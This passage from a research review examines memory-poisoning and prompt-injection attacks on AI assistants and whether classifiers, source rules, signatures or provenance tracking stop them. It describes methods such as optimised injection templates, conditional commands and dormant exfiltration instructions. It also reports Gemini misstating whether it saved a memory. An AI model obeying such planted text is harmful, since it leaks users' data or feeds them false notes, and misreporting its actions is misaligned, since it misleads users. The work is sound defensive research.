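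Publishing an attack also changes what later tests of it measure. Once the wording is public, a developer can add it to a classifier's training data or block it specifically. If the attack then fails, the classifier may have learned only that wording, or the fix may be outside the classifier, as when Anthropic moved memories out of the system prompt. Microsoft reports that several previously known behaviours no longer work in its Copilot assistant, but it doesn't attribute this to any particular safeguard. Repeating an old attack is a good way to check whether a company has fixed a known problem, but it doesn't test whether a classifier can handle new wording.

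### Twenty-four successes out of 25

Pulipaka and colleagues tested their attack by hand on the public websites of four assistants, using only attacks that had already succeeded on the same model in their laboratory setup. The false note entered memory in 24 of 25 cases on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude, 22 of 25 on Kimi and 16 of 25 on Gemini. The researchers wanted to know whether the setup behaved like the real products, and expected a result near 100% if it did. Because the attacks were preselected, the 96% results on ChatGPT and Claude are not overall success rates.

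Let L mean that an attack succeeded in the laboratory and S that it succeeds on the website. The overall success rate on the website is

P(S) = P(S | L) P(L) + P(S | not L) P(not L).

The website test estimates only P(S | L), the probability that an attack works on the website given that it succeeded in the laboratory. For Claude, 334 of 700 laboratory attacks succeeded, of which 321 targeted conversations and 13 targeted later actions. On the website, 18 of 19 attacks on conversations worked, as did all six attacks on later actions. If the same proportions held for all 334, about 317 would work, or 45% of the original 700.

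Nobody tried the other 366 attacks on the website. If all of them failed there too, the overall rate would be 45%, and if all of them worked, it would be 98%. The same calculation for ChatGPT gives a range of only 93–95%, because 691 of the 700 attacks had worked in the laboratory, so the selection excluded only nine. The selection therefore matters much more for Claude than for ChatGPT, although both have the same headline result. These ranges ignore the uncertainty from testing only 25 cases.

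The 25 cases also shared one optimised template, though their documents and false notes differed. If a classifier was running, the 24 successes would be closer to one evasion repeated 24 times than to 24 separate evasions.

In the test, ChatGPT and Claude stored false notes from documents despite whatever protections they had at the time. This doesn't establish that any classifier failed, because someone using a website can't see whether one is running.

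The Gemini results show why testers need to inspect the memory itself. In some runs, Gemini replied that it couldn't form memories even though the feature was on. In others, it replied that it had saved a memory, but none appeared in the user's list. A tester who relied on these replies would have counted some failed attacks as successes.

### Public competitions

In a public competition, the organisers know which defence was running and record failures as well as successes. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. Each entrant wrote an email meant to make the assistant send an unauthorised message when the user asked for something else, such as a summary of recent emails. To succeed, the email had to reach the model, get past the defence and make the assistant send the right content to the right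 address. Fomin's LLMail attacks come from this competition.

Phase 1 ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and received 370,724 submissions, of which about 3,000 (0.8%) succeeded completely. Phase 2 ran in March and April 2025 with stronger defences and received 90,916 submissions.

The detectors missed about half the emails that reached the model in Phase 1, so the 99.2% figure is not their detection rate. Only 1.7% of the undetected emails did everything the attacker wanted, while 11.7% of the detected emails would have done so if the system had let them through. These figures combine levels with different defences. As in Biswas's tests of reworded attacks, getting past a detector often made an attack less effective.

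The defences look worse when the results are counted by team. Microsoft trained one of the detectors, a classifier called Prompt Shield, on private data. On one of the harder levels, where the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried to beat Prompt Shield eventually did. The figure was 44% for a probe called TaskTracker and 32% for a prompted judge. Across all levels, successful teams made an average of 89 failed submissions before beating Prompt Shield, 159 before TaskTracker and 506 before the judge. These averages exclude teams that never succeeded, and a few very persistent teams raised them.

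The success rate per attacker can therefore be high even when the rate per attempt is low, as the earlier formula for repeated attempts predicts. The entrants also knew how each defence worked, learned which objectives each submission had met and faced no penalty for failure. Someone who plants a false note in a stranger's assistant normally gets none of this information. But attackers can practise on their own accounts, and Rehberger needed only a month's subscription to Gemini Advanced to develop his demonstration.

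Phase 2 of the competition came closest to testing novel phrasing. The organisers added a blocklist that rejected Phase 1 attacks and paraphrases of them, so entrants had to use wording new to the competition. Afterwards, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran several detectors on every attack that had made the assistant use its email tool, 25,323 from Phase 1 and 3,688 from Phase 2. The table lists the miss rates.

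| Detector | Phase 1 attacks | Phase 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield, original | 39.6% | 57.5% |
| Prompt Shield, updated | 32.2% | 51.3% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Prompted judge | 0.6% | 3.5% |

The miss rate for both versions of Prompt Shield was 18 to 19 percentage points higher in Phase 2. Each version stayed the same in both phases, so the difference must come from the attacks. This result, based on thousands of attacks by many people, is what one would expect if trained classifiers have trouble with new wording.

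However, besides adding the blocklist in Phase 2, the organisers gave the assistant defensive instructions and removed certain special characters from the emails, so the attacks may have changed in ways unrelated to the ban on paraphrases. Prompt Shield's training data is also private, so wording that was new to the competition was not necessarily new to the classifier. The Phase 1 attacks may have been unfamiliar to it as well, which could help explain why the original version missed almost 40% of them.

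All three versions of TaskTracker missed fewer attacks in Phase 2 than in Phase 1, perhaps because the attacks had to be more forceful to overcome the assistant's new instructions. The judge missed more, but still only 3.5%. These results are fairly encouraging about new wording if "classifier" includes prompted judges, but discouraging if it means a small trained model that reads only the text.

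The miss rates also depend on the detection thresholds, which Abdelnabi and colleagues set high enough that neither Prompt Shield nor TaskTracker flagged any of the harmless emails written for the competition. Lower thresholds would have caught more attacks, but even the high ones might flag many harmless emails in real inboxes, which are full of requests.

A lack of context may explain some of the misses better than new wording does. Many of the attacks read like normal work emails in which a colleague asks for something to be sent. A classifier can't tell from the text alone whether such a request is meant for the user or the assistant, or whether the user would want the assistant to act on it.

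The competition still gives a better idea of what attackers can do than many fixed benchmarks. AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, mostly repeats a few simple attack templates, and a basic classifier cut the attack success rate on it to 8%. The competition's emails were far more varied. When the researchers sorted the 208,095 distinct submissions into 500 groups by wording, the 20 largest groups each contained only 1,000 to 3,000 submissions.

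Abdelnabi and colleagues published the submissions, so developers can now train classifiers on them. A high score on this dataset will mean less unless the developer kept the tested attacks out of training. The researchers recommend splitting the data by team and by phase, because one team often submitted many similar versions of an attack. New wordings based on the published strategies can still work. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks using a list of 12 attack families from successful Phase 2 submissions, and 90 of the new attacks worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. No detector screened these attacks, so the results reflect the models' own resistance.

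Other competitions provide less evidence about classifiers. Two recent ones, run by Zou and colleagues and by Bazinska and colleagues, also used injections hidden in outside content, but Abdelnabi and colleagues note that neither added external defences. The successful attacks therefore show weaknesses in the underlying models. An older game, Gandalf, did include classifiers, but its players typed their attacks directly and tried to extract a secret.

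Most of these competitions don't test memory. In LLMail-Inject, an email succeeded if the assistant sent a message immediately, so the attack never had to pass through a summary, stay in storage or be relevant to a later conversation. But a false note in memory doesn't have to make the assistant do anything as conspicuous as emailing a stranger, and it may contain no request.

### Promotional memories in real traffic

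In February 2026, Microsoft reported real attempts to plant memories in AI assistants, which it found by reviewing 60 days of links to the assistants in email traffic. The 50 promotional prompts it found came from genuine businesses in fields including finance, health and law, and one business sold security products. The links were usually behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. The pre-filled request for a summary also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts contained whole passages of advertising.

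Microsoft traced the trend to free tools for adding such buttons to a website. These tools may explain why many of the prompts are so alike, and their use means the 31 companies probably didn't each devise their own attack.

These observations don't give a success rate. Microsoft counted distinct prompts but doesn't report how many emails contained each one, how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the note. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but gives no figures. Copilot filters known patterns of prompt injection, so some kind of detector was active in at least one of the targeted products. Its miss rate can't be calculated without counts of blocked and successful attempts.

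The review also can't show how many attempts went unnoticed. All 50 prompts contained explicit commands, but that could partly reflect how Microsoft searched for them. The search queries it recommends to other companies find links with words such as "remember", "trusted" and "cite". If Microsoft used similar words in its own review, it would have missed a prompt that planted a false fact with different wording. It would also have missed false notes hidden in web pages or documents, because it covered only links in emails. The 50 prompts are therefore a minimum count for one route of attack and not a representative sample of memory poisoning.

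These links would be difficult for an instruction classifier even though their wording is familiar. The request arrives as the user's own message, so a classifier that screens only outside documents never checks it. A classifier that also screens users' messages will encounter genuine requests to remember a favourite website as a reliable source. As with the expense rule, the genuine and malicious text may be the same, so the system would need a record of whether the user typed the request or a link supplied it.

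## Comparisons of a classifier alone with other and combined defences

Several defences don't depend on recognising an attack's wording. One records who supplied each text. Others limit what an agent saves, ask the user to approve it, compare memories when the agent retrieves them, or restrict the actions a memory can lead to. If one of these stops attacks that a classifier misses, with drawbacks users would accept, a developer has little reason to rely on the classifier alone.

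Most of these defences work equally well against both kinds of attack that a classifier can miss, which are commands in unfamiliar wording and false facts with no command. One example is a rule that outside documents may never write to memory. That rule fails for other reasons, such as when the software misidentifies a text's source.

### Saving less

Dash and colleagues found that OpenClaw stored 8.33% of plain false facts and Hermes stored 64.50%. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, and neither had a classifier. To bring Hermes down to OpenClaw's rate, a classifier would have to catch 87% of the attacks that Hermes would otherwise store. With PromptArmor's 42.50% detection rate on weak-signal attacks, Hermes would still store about 37% of the false facts. This is a rough estimate, because the weak-signal group includes other kinds of attack and the attacks PromptArmor catches may not be the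 ones Hermes stores.

The agents differ in more than their write policy. Each ran with its own default system prompt and settings, and Hermes, unlike OpenClaw, can turn finished tasks into reusable skills. If Hermes condenses its memory automatically, contrary to its documentation, false claims have another way to enter that memory.

The agents also retrieve stored notes differently. Hermes loads them at the start of each session, while OpenClaw has to call a search tool. On Hermes, 42.12% of the stored false facts influenced a later session, compared with 5.93% on OpenClaw. Multiplying these rates by the storage rates gives an end-to-end success rate for these attacks of about 27% on Hermes and 0.5% on OpenClaw. A cleaner test of write policy would change only the retention instructions within one agent.

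OpenClaw's restraint helped much less against conditional commands, which take effect when the user gives a common affirmative reply. It stored 67.89% of them, compared with 76.00% for Hermes. These commands give a classifier more to detect, and PromptArmor caught 84.44% of strong-signal attacks. If it caught conditional commands at that rate, and detection were independent of storage, OpenClaw would store about 11% of them. A strict write policy and a classifier therefore look complementary, but Dash and colleagues didn't test them together.

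An agent that saves less will also lose some true information. Dash and colleagues didn't measure how many legitimate facts each agent failed to save, so the 8.33% could mean that OpenClaw is selective about what it saves or just that it saves little.

### Telling the model not to save outside content

A developer can also instruct the model itself not to form memories at the request of outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues tested prompt hardening, which adds this rule to the system prompt, and an optimised version in which a program called GEPA repeatedly refined the rule against evasive attacks. They also tested content marking, which puts tags around outside text and adds a strict reminder not to save anything from it.

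The table gives the percentage of attempts that stored a false note about the user's preferences, beliefs or similar matters. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the original attack and the second is for an attack optimised against the defence.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 99.8 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Simple hardening | 96.8 / 93.2 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 89.4 / 96.6 |
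| Optimised hardening | 0.0 / 2.6 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 |
| Marking | 69.6 / 84.0 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 |
| Simple hardening and marking | 16.0 / 26.4 | 1.8 / 2.6 | 3.4 / 3.0 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

(For optimised hardening on DeepSeek, the paper's text gives 21.8% where its table has 25.2%.)

Optimised hardening appeared to work very well until the attack adapted to it, and the change was largest on Kimi. The prompt was refined against one set of attacks and did badly on another, much the same problem that a trained classifier has with new wording. Marking held up far better on Kimi but did little on DeepSeek. Optimised hardening stopped every attack of both kinds on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so results on one model don't reliably predict results on another.

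The adapted attack was sometimes weaker than the original, as with marking on DeepSeek. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher number in each pair is the more useful estimate.

Neither version of hardening stopped the models from saving things when users directly asked them to. The test didn't cover requests to remember something from an email, such as a meeting time. Marking could easily interfere with these requests, since it tells the model to save nothing from the tagged text.

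### Restricting what outside content can store or cause

Software outside the model can enforce restrictions more reliably. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) tested several such restrictions on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email, which plants a dormant instruction in the assistant's memory. When the user later mentions a sensitive subject such as tax or health, the assistant emails the details to the attacker. The researchers used an automated search to develop a separate attack for each subject, type of memory and defence, then tried it on new cases. In the results below, 100 harmless sessions separated the planting from the sensitive conversation.

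The researchers compared four kinds of memory: a list that the assistant edits with a tool, facts that a second model extracts (using the open-source framework Mem0), a searchable index of past conversations, and the conversation history itself. The table shows the attack success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the average success rate on harmless tasks in brackets. A dash marks a combination that they considered unworkable.

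| Defence | Edited list | Extracted facts | Searchable index | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% (74%) | 80% (94%) | 85% (99%) | 100% (86%) |
| Store only the user's messages | – | 10% (76%) | 5% (89%) | 5% (75%) |
| No writes after reading the inbox | 0% (54%) | 5% (66%) | 5% (71%) | 0% (57%) |
| 80-character limit | 85% (59%) | 20% (79%) | 30% (89%) | – |
| Information-flow policy | 0% (51%) | 0% (65%) | 0% (71%) | 0% (57%) |

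The two rules about sources removed most of the risk without assessing any wording. Some of the remaining successes may not involve memory, since the attack also succeeded in 5% of cases when the assistant had no memory. In those cases, the assistant may have read the malicious email again. Each percentage seems to be based on 20 cases, so 5% is a single success.

The length limit is much less dependable, because an attacker can write a shorter instruction. It gave no protection on Gemini with the edited list, and still reduced normal performance by 15 percentage points.

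The information-flow policy lets the assistant store outside content, but the software blocks the email-sending tools in every tainted session. A session becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory, and anything it then saves is tainted too. Das and colleagues prove that this prevents the attack, provided that the software labels every untrusted source and controls every way of sending data out. The policy doesn't prevent a false memory from changing an answer, so an assistant could still recommend the attacker's brand of drinks.

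These rules are costly because each one disables particular tasks. To make this visible, Das and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of the success rates u₁, …, uₙ on their seven types of task:

H = n / (1/u₁ + … + 1/uₙ).

H is zero if the assistant fails completely at any one type of task. With the searchable index, H was 99% without a defence, 70% when only the user's messages were stored, and zero under both the inbox rule and the information-flow policy. The inbox rule stopped the assistant from remembering anything from a session in which it had read email. The information-flow policy stopped it from sending a reply after reading an email.

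Storing only the user's messages harms a narrower range of tasks. The assistant forgets what it said, such as a study plan it drew up for the user, and success on tasks that require recalling this fell from 95% to 25%. However, when memory stored extracted facts, the same rule improved success on some other tasks by 42 percentage points, which Das and colleagues attribute to less clutter in memory.

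### Tracing what a memory came from

Blocking every outgoing message after the assistant has read an email is a blunt measure. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, try to block only the actions that depend on untrusted content. Their system signs each memory on behalf of whoever wrote it and records which earlier entries were in front of the model at the time. It also gives each of these parent entries p a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for its influence on the new memory c. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a new memory takes the worst level among its influential parents:

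trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ },

where τ is a fixed cut-off. The agent can still recall an untrusted memory in conversation, but a gate refuses to let it justify a payment, an outgoing email or another sensitive action.

Ouyang and Hou prove that a memory stays untrusted however many times the agent summarises it, as long as every link back to the outside source has a weight above the threshold τ. The proof also assumes that the signing keys are secret and that no one has tampered with the software.

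The weak point of this defence is how it sets the weights. The simplest method gives everything in the model's context a weight of 1, which keeps the trail intact but also marks many harmless memories as untrusted. A more selective method has a second language model score each parent's influence. In one of the paper's scripted examples, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later weight is 0.7 times the previous one. The fourth link has a weight of 0.31 and the fifth 0.22, so a cut-off of 0.3 would lose the trail at the fifth summary.

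If no parent passes the cut-off, the system treats the new memory as fully trusted. This is the permissive choice for security, although Ouyang and Hou call it conservative. Developers can reverse this default, but doing so causes more false alarms. The scoring model also reads the attacker's text, so it has the same weakness as a prompted judge, although Ouyang and Hou present the text as data and limit its length.

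In a scripted test with three kinds of attack, an undefended system failed against all three, signatures alone stopped one, and MemLineage stopped all of them. The scripts fixed how the attacker and the agent behaved, so this mainly confirms that the mechanism follows its rules. With live models, an outside document led to a sensitive action on GPT-5.3-Codex in 5 of 20 trials (25%) without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. The 95% confidence interval for the MemLineage result extends to 16%.

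MemLineage can also repair an action instead of refusing it. If the recipient of a payment comes from untrusted text and a trusted bill gives a different one, the gate uses the one from the bill. Of six banking tasks under attack, the agent completed two without a defence, four when the gate only refused actions, and five with repair. However, the trusted values came from the benchmark's own answers. In practice, a bank or similar source would have to provide them.

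### Signatures and repeated sampling

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) also uses signatures. A server signs each memory when the agent writes it, and the system ignores unsigned entries at retrieval. In 15 scenarios about an invented company's policies, when attackers inserted entries directly into the database, signing cut their success rate from 93–100% to zero. A filter that combined keywords with simple statistical checks, which is cruder than a trained classifier, left the rate at 87–100%.

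A signature of this kind might have stopped MemoryTrap, in which a program overwrote Claude Code's memory files, if the program couldn't get the key. It doesn't help when the agent reads a malicious page and writes the false note itself, because the server signs that note too.

For signed entries, Sharma adds a second defence. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves m memories, draws k of them at random and generates an answer. It does this several times, a judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins. If t of the m memories are false, the chance that a draw contains none of them is

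C(m − t, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one false entry among 20 memories and draws of five, this is 75%. The false entry appears in the other 25% of draws, so the chance that it appears in at least three draws out of five is 10.4%. Sharma measured a success rate of 8.0% in 450 trials.

The protection weakens quickly if the attacker adds more false entries. The bound rises to 40.2% with two false entries among 20 and to 68.4% with three. In a smaller store, with ten genuine entries and three false ones, attacks succeeded 92.7% of the time. The system therefore needs some other control, such as a limit on how many entries each person can create.

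Random sampling suppresses a true fact as readily as a false one. If only one of 20 memories contains the right expense limit, that memory will also appear in most of the draws only about 10% of the time. Sharma reports that accuracy on harmless questions fell only from 90% to 85%, but the study ran just 80 such trials across four configurations. If they were evenly divided, the difference is one question out of 20.

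Sharma's algorithm gives the judge only the question and the answer, which aren't enough to know an invented company's expense limit, so the judge presumably also had the answer key that came with each scenario. A company that already had such a key could check the memories against it directly.

Sharma also tested a simpler check in the style of A-MemGuard, an earlier defence. The check compares an answer that uses memory with one that doesn't, and gives the answer without memory if they differ. Attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time. Since a model can't know a company's private rules without its memory, this check would probably throw out many true rules too.

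### Asking the user

A user can approve memory writes, which Hermes offers as an option, or decide on actions that MemLineage's gate has blocked. Confirmation can work whether or not the text contains an instruction, as long as the user knows whether the text is true. Someone can easily reject a note recording their preference for a brand they have never bought, but a new employee may not know whether an expense rule is real.

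The user also has to approve the exact note. In Rehberger's attack on Gemini, an ordinary reply from the user was enough to trigger the memory write. A system could limit approval requests to notes that came from outside content or that a classifier flagged as suspicious. None of the studies compared here measured how often users approve false notes.

### What a classifier adds

Classifiers are still useful despite the comparisons above. A small trained classifier takes little compute, whereas Sharma's sampling needs ten model calls for each question instead of one. Crude attacks also occur outside the laboratory, as Microsoft's promotional prompts show.

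A classifier may also disrupt normal use less. In the tests by Dash and colleagues, PromptArmor flagged 1% of harmless texts, while the rule against writing to memory after reading the inbox disabled whole types of task. An email assistant that must remember contacts and appointments from messages can't adopt that rule. A classifier combined with limits on later actions may suit it better, though losing 1% of harmless notes still matters if they are important.

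The classifier's alerts are also useful, even if it misses most attacks, as long as false alarms are rare. If it catches one malicious document and the system has recorded where each memory came from, an operator can review everything else from that source, including false facts that contained no command.

Dash and colleagues propose, but do not test, a different kind of check that would compare each stored memory with rules on what the agent may store, which actions it may take and which addresses it may contact. This could catch a note that sends the user to an unapproved login page, even if its wording is ordinary.

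### Whether the layers fail together

Suppose a classifier misses 40% of attacks and a second defence misses 10%. If their failures are independent, 4% of attacks get past both. If the classifier also misses every attack that the second defence misses, 10% get past both, and the classifier adds nothing. If they never miss the same attack, none get past both.

Pulipaka and colleagues' table allows a rough check of whether simple hardening and marking reinforce each other. If each reduced the success rate by the same proportion in combination as it did alone, 68% of the original attacks would still work on GPT-5.4 and 73% on DeepSeek. The measured rates were 16% and 68%, so the two defences reinforced each other strongly on GPT-5.4 and only slightly on DeepSeek. However, both are instructions to the same model, so this is only weak evidence about combining a classifier with a separate rule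 about sources.

Two detectors that look for commands will tend to miss the same false facts. A source rule has a better chance of catching them because it uses different evidence, but some attacks can defeat both. For example, Microsoft's promotional links bypass a classifier that screens only outside documents, and they would also pass a rule that stores only user messages. A server that signs all of the agent's writes would sign the resulting note too.

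It is hard to say how often this happens in general, because none of the five studies ran a classifier, a source rule and the combination of the two on the same attacks. Das and colleagues tested their four defences separately and without a classifier, and Pulipaka and colleagues tested their document scanner separately from hardening and marking.

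## What test would show that a classifier is insufficient

To find out whether a classifier is enough alone, researchers would have to withhold whole families of memory attack from its training, put it in front of a working agent, and count how many of the withheld attacks get into memory. None of the studies described so far did all of this. Most of what the test requires already exists, and the hardest part would be collecting enough attacks that really differ from one another.

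### Setting the limits first

A company might decide to rely on a classifier alone if, for example, at most 1% of attacks get a false note into memory and the classifier blocks at most 1% of harmless texts. The company should write down both limits before anyone sees a result. Otherwise a developer could lower the threshold until the classifier blocked enough attacks, then decide that the resulting false-positive rate was acceptable. If one attacker can make many attempts, the success rate allowed per attempt has to be far below the overall risk the company will accept.

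The company also has to describe the attacker, including what they know about the system, how many attempts they get and whether they learn the outcome of each. A classifier that is good enough against advertisers who all use the same free tool could still fail against someone who spends a month studying one assistant.

The developer then freezes the classifier and its threshold. For each of their own detectors, Shire and Kim chose a threshold on a separate validation set and kept it for every later test. They also published checksums of their test files, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. Freezing only the training recipe isn't enough, because repeating the training can produce a different classifier. When Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random seed, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

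### Finding attacks that are new

The withheld families must stay out of the training data and out of the data used to choose the threshold. Testers should group attacks by strategy, since a command to remember a hotel is hardly new to a classifier trained on commands to remember a restaurant. Leaving out whole datasets, as Fomin did, doesn't guarantee new strategies.

Testers also need to search for near-duplicates between the training and test texts. Fomin found that 10.5% of the texts in his 18 datasets were exact copies of texts in another dataset. The copies were all harmless, so they could have made false positives look rarer but couldn't have made detection look better. Software can find copies and texts with similar meanings, but it is less reliable at finding attacks that share a template but differ in subject, so a person should check for those.

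The best source of new attacks is people who have seen neither the training data nor the classifier's results. Several people should write attacks for each family, so that the classifier can't succeed just by recognising one person's style. Other people then review the attacks. Gao and colleagues had reviewers check 2,575 candidate cases on criteria such as realism, harmfulness and whether an agent could store the text. The review must finish before anyone runs the classifier, because a tester who drops attacks afterwards can produce almost any miss rate.

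Testers should include many weak-signal attacks and report the miss rate for those attacks separately. The harmless texts should include ordinary requests to remember something, as well as true facts and policies written in the same form as the false ones in the attacks. If the only harmless texts were news articles, a classifier could pass by blocking everything that looks like a memory.

A low false-positive limit also requires very accurate labels. In Shire and Kim's audit of 200 supposedly harmless texts, the first author judged three, or 1.5%, to be not clearly harmless, which is more than the 1% limit in this example. A second person, who couldn't see the original labels or the detectors' scores, agreed on 199 of the 200 texts. Testers should settle disputed labels before the test, while nobody knows which answer would favour the classifier.

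### Running the agent

For every attack, testers should record whether the classifier blocked the text, whether the agent stored the false note, and whether the note affected a later session. In Gao and colleagues' results, defences that check notes when they are written blocked an average of 40.19% of attacks with one openly harmful note, while an average of 25.79% of those attacks changed a later response. The remaining third got past the check but had no effect, either because the agent didn't retrieve the note or because the note made no difference. Someone who measured only later effects might have credited the defences with stopping about 74% of the attacks.

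An agent can also give a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the attack, so Gao and colleagues ran each task once with clean memory and once with poisoned memory. The poisoned notes were responsible for most of the corrupted responses. Removing them from what the agent had retrieved made 95.7% of the corrupted responses clean for attacks with one openly harmful note, 88.9% for attacks spread over several notes, and 92.2% for attacks that wait for a particular task.

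The test should run the same attacks against the agent with no defence, with the classifier alone, and with the classifier plus other checks, such as a rule about sources. The run with no defence shows how many attacks the agent ignores on its own. A fourth run, using the other checks without the classifier, would show whether the classifier adds anything to them.

Gao and colleagues ran part of this comparison. They combined a consistency check on new notes, a filter for unusual notes and a retrieval method that favours reliable sources. Used separately, the three defences left corruption rates of 20.09%, 43.39% and 52.42%. Used together, they left a rate of 10.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean tasks. But the combination didn't include Prompt Guard, so the result doesn't show how much an instruction classifier would add to the other checks or gain from them.

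Testing both systems on the same attacks makes small differences easier to detect, because only attacks with different outcomes distinguish the systems. Suppose that, out of 300 independent attacks, 12 get into memory only with the classifier alone and 2 only with the combined system. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the combined system would occur about 0.6% of the time.

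Agents don't always behave the same way twice, so testers should run each attack several times and state whether they are counting attacks or runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The same prompt can produce a harmful response in one run and a harmless one in the next, so this count doesn't show what share of responses were harmful. Running 60 attacks five times each still tests only 60 attacks, so repeated runs are not a substitute for more attacks.

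### How much 300 attacks can prove

Suppose the classifier lets through none of 300 attacks. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the attacks are independent and the miss rate is u, the chance of seeing no misses in n attacks is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300 this is 0.99%, just within the company's limit. A quick approximation is 3/n.

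The attacks are unlikely to be independent, however. If the classifier catches one attack from a family, it will probably catch others. The usual correction divides the number of attacks by the design effect, which depends on the number of attacks per family, m, and the correlation within families, ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the 300 attacks are 10 families of 30 and the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. The 300 attacks then carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 15%. The 15% is rough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that the design effect is an approximation for variances, so using the effective number in the formula for independent attacks is a first-order heuristic.

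Writing more attacks in the same families barely helps. With 10 families and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent attacks cannot exceed 10/0.5 = 20, even with thousands of wordings per family. If the testers instead wrote three attacks in each of 100 families, the same total of 300 attacks would count as 150 independent ones, and the upper bound would be about 2%.

Testers also can't estimate the correlation from a test with no misses, because every attack had the same result. They would have to take a value from earlier tests or show the bound for several values. If the classifier misses some attacks, they can calculate a clustered standard error, a measure of uncertainty that allows for related test items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it for groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. If the results within a group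 always agree, the calculation treats the whole group as one observation.

This method needs many groups. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50. With 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate have an actual rate of 8–12%. Ten attack families would therefore be too few even if the classifier missed some attacks.

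To show that a classifier fails, testers need enough misses to make bad luck an unlikely explanation. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of four or more misses in 100 independent attacks would be 1.8%, so four misses are enough to reject, at the 5% level, the claim that the rate is at most 1%. Three misses would neither reject the claim nor confirm it, because the chance of three or more is 7.9% and the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is then 7.6%. Testers would have to run more attacks.

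A test of 100 attacks can easily fail to expose a bad classifier. A classifier with a true miss rate of 5% will miss four or more of the attacks in about 74% of such tests, and one with a true miss rate of 3% will do so in only about 35%.

Correlation between attacks also affects how much the misses show. Suppose the 100 attacks are 10 families of 10, the classifier catches or misses each family as a whole, and it misses 1% of all families. The chance that the test includes at least one missed family is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Ten misses in one family would then be weaker evidence against the classifier than four misses in four unrelated families.

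False positives should be tested the same way. To show that the false-positive rate is at most 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 independent harmless texts, and the classifier would have to block none of them. Notes from one user are likely to be correlated, like attacks from one family.

All these calculations concern attacks like the ones in the test. They don't cover strategies that none of the writers thought of.

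### Retraining to find the cause of a miss

A high miss rate doesn't show why the classifier failed. To find the cause, testers can train the classifier on some examples from an attack family it mostly missed. They then set the threshold again to keep the false-positive rate within the limit, and test the classifier on fresh attacks from that family, written by different people. Finally, they test it on another family that it missed before and that is still excluded from training.

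The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of results. "Matching true notes" are genuine memories in the same form as the false ones.

| Fresh attacks, same family | Other missed family | Matching true notes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | Caught | Allowed | The training data had too little variety |
| Caught | Missed | Allowed | The training data lacked this family, and other families may need their own examples |
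| Caught | Caught or missed | Blocked | The text alone may not separate false notes from true ones |
| Missed | Missed | Allowed | Unclear |

If the classifier catches only the family of attacks it was trained on, the developer can fix each weakness after finding it, but the classifier is still unreliable against the next new strategy. For a company that wants to rely on the classifier alone, this is nearly as bad as if the text itself didn't contain enough information to detect the attack.

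The test must include true notes that match the false ones. Suppose retraining raises detection of a family of false policies from 20% to 60%, while the share of true policies blocked rises from 1% to 41%. The gap between the two rates stays at 19 percentage points, so the classifier is blocking more policies in general without getting better at distinguishing false ones from true ones. This might not show in the overall false-positive rate if policies were only a small part of the harmless texts.

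If retraining doesn't improve the classifier, it may be too small or have too few training examples. Testers can try a larger model and more examples to see whether performance improves. They can also give the classifier a reliable source label. If it then separates poisoned notes from legitimate ones, while every text-only version fails, the missing information was probably the source.

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, provide good evidence that classifiers miss some attacks because their training data lacks similar examples. They studied hidden instructions that take effect only when a later condition is met. At a false-positive rate of 1%, three existing classifiers caught at most 52.7% of these attacks. They then trained detectors on artificial examples of the attacks. With no defence, 34.3% of the attacks made an agent carry out the attacker's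 action. Retrained versions of existing classifiers reduced this to 7.5–8.1%, and the researchers' own detector, set to a false-positive rate of 5%, reduced it to 3.0%. They conclude that the attacks were unfamiliar to the classifiers but not inherently undetectable.

This conclusion is convincing for attacks that contain an instruction. But it doesn't show that the detectors would catch another family of attacks, because one program generated both the training attacks and the researchers' main collection of test attacks. The harmless training texts for the researchers' own detector were real emails, so that detector could also have learned to tell artificial text from real text. The attacks didn't have to survive in long-term memory, and the researchers say their detector is not hardened against attackers who adapt.

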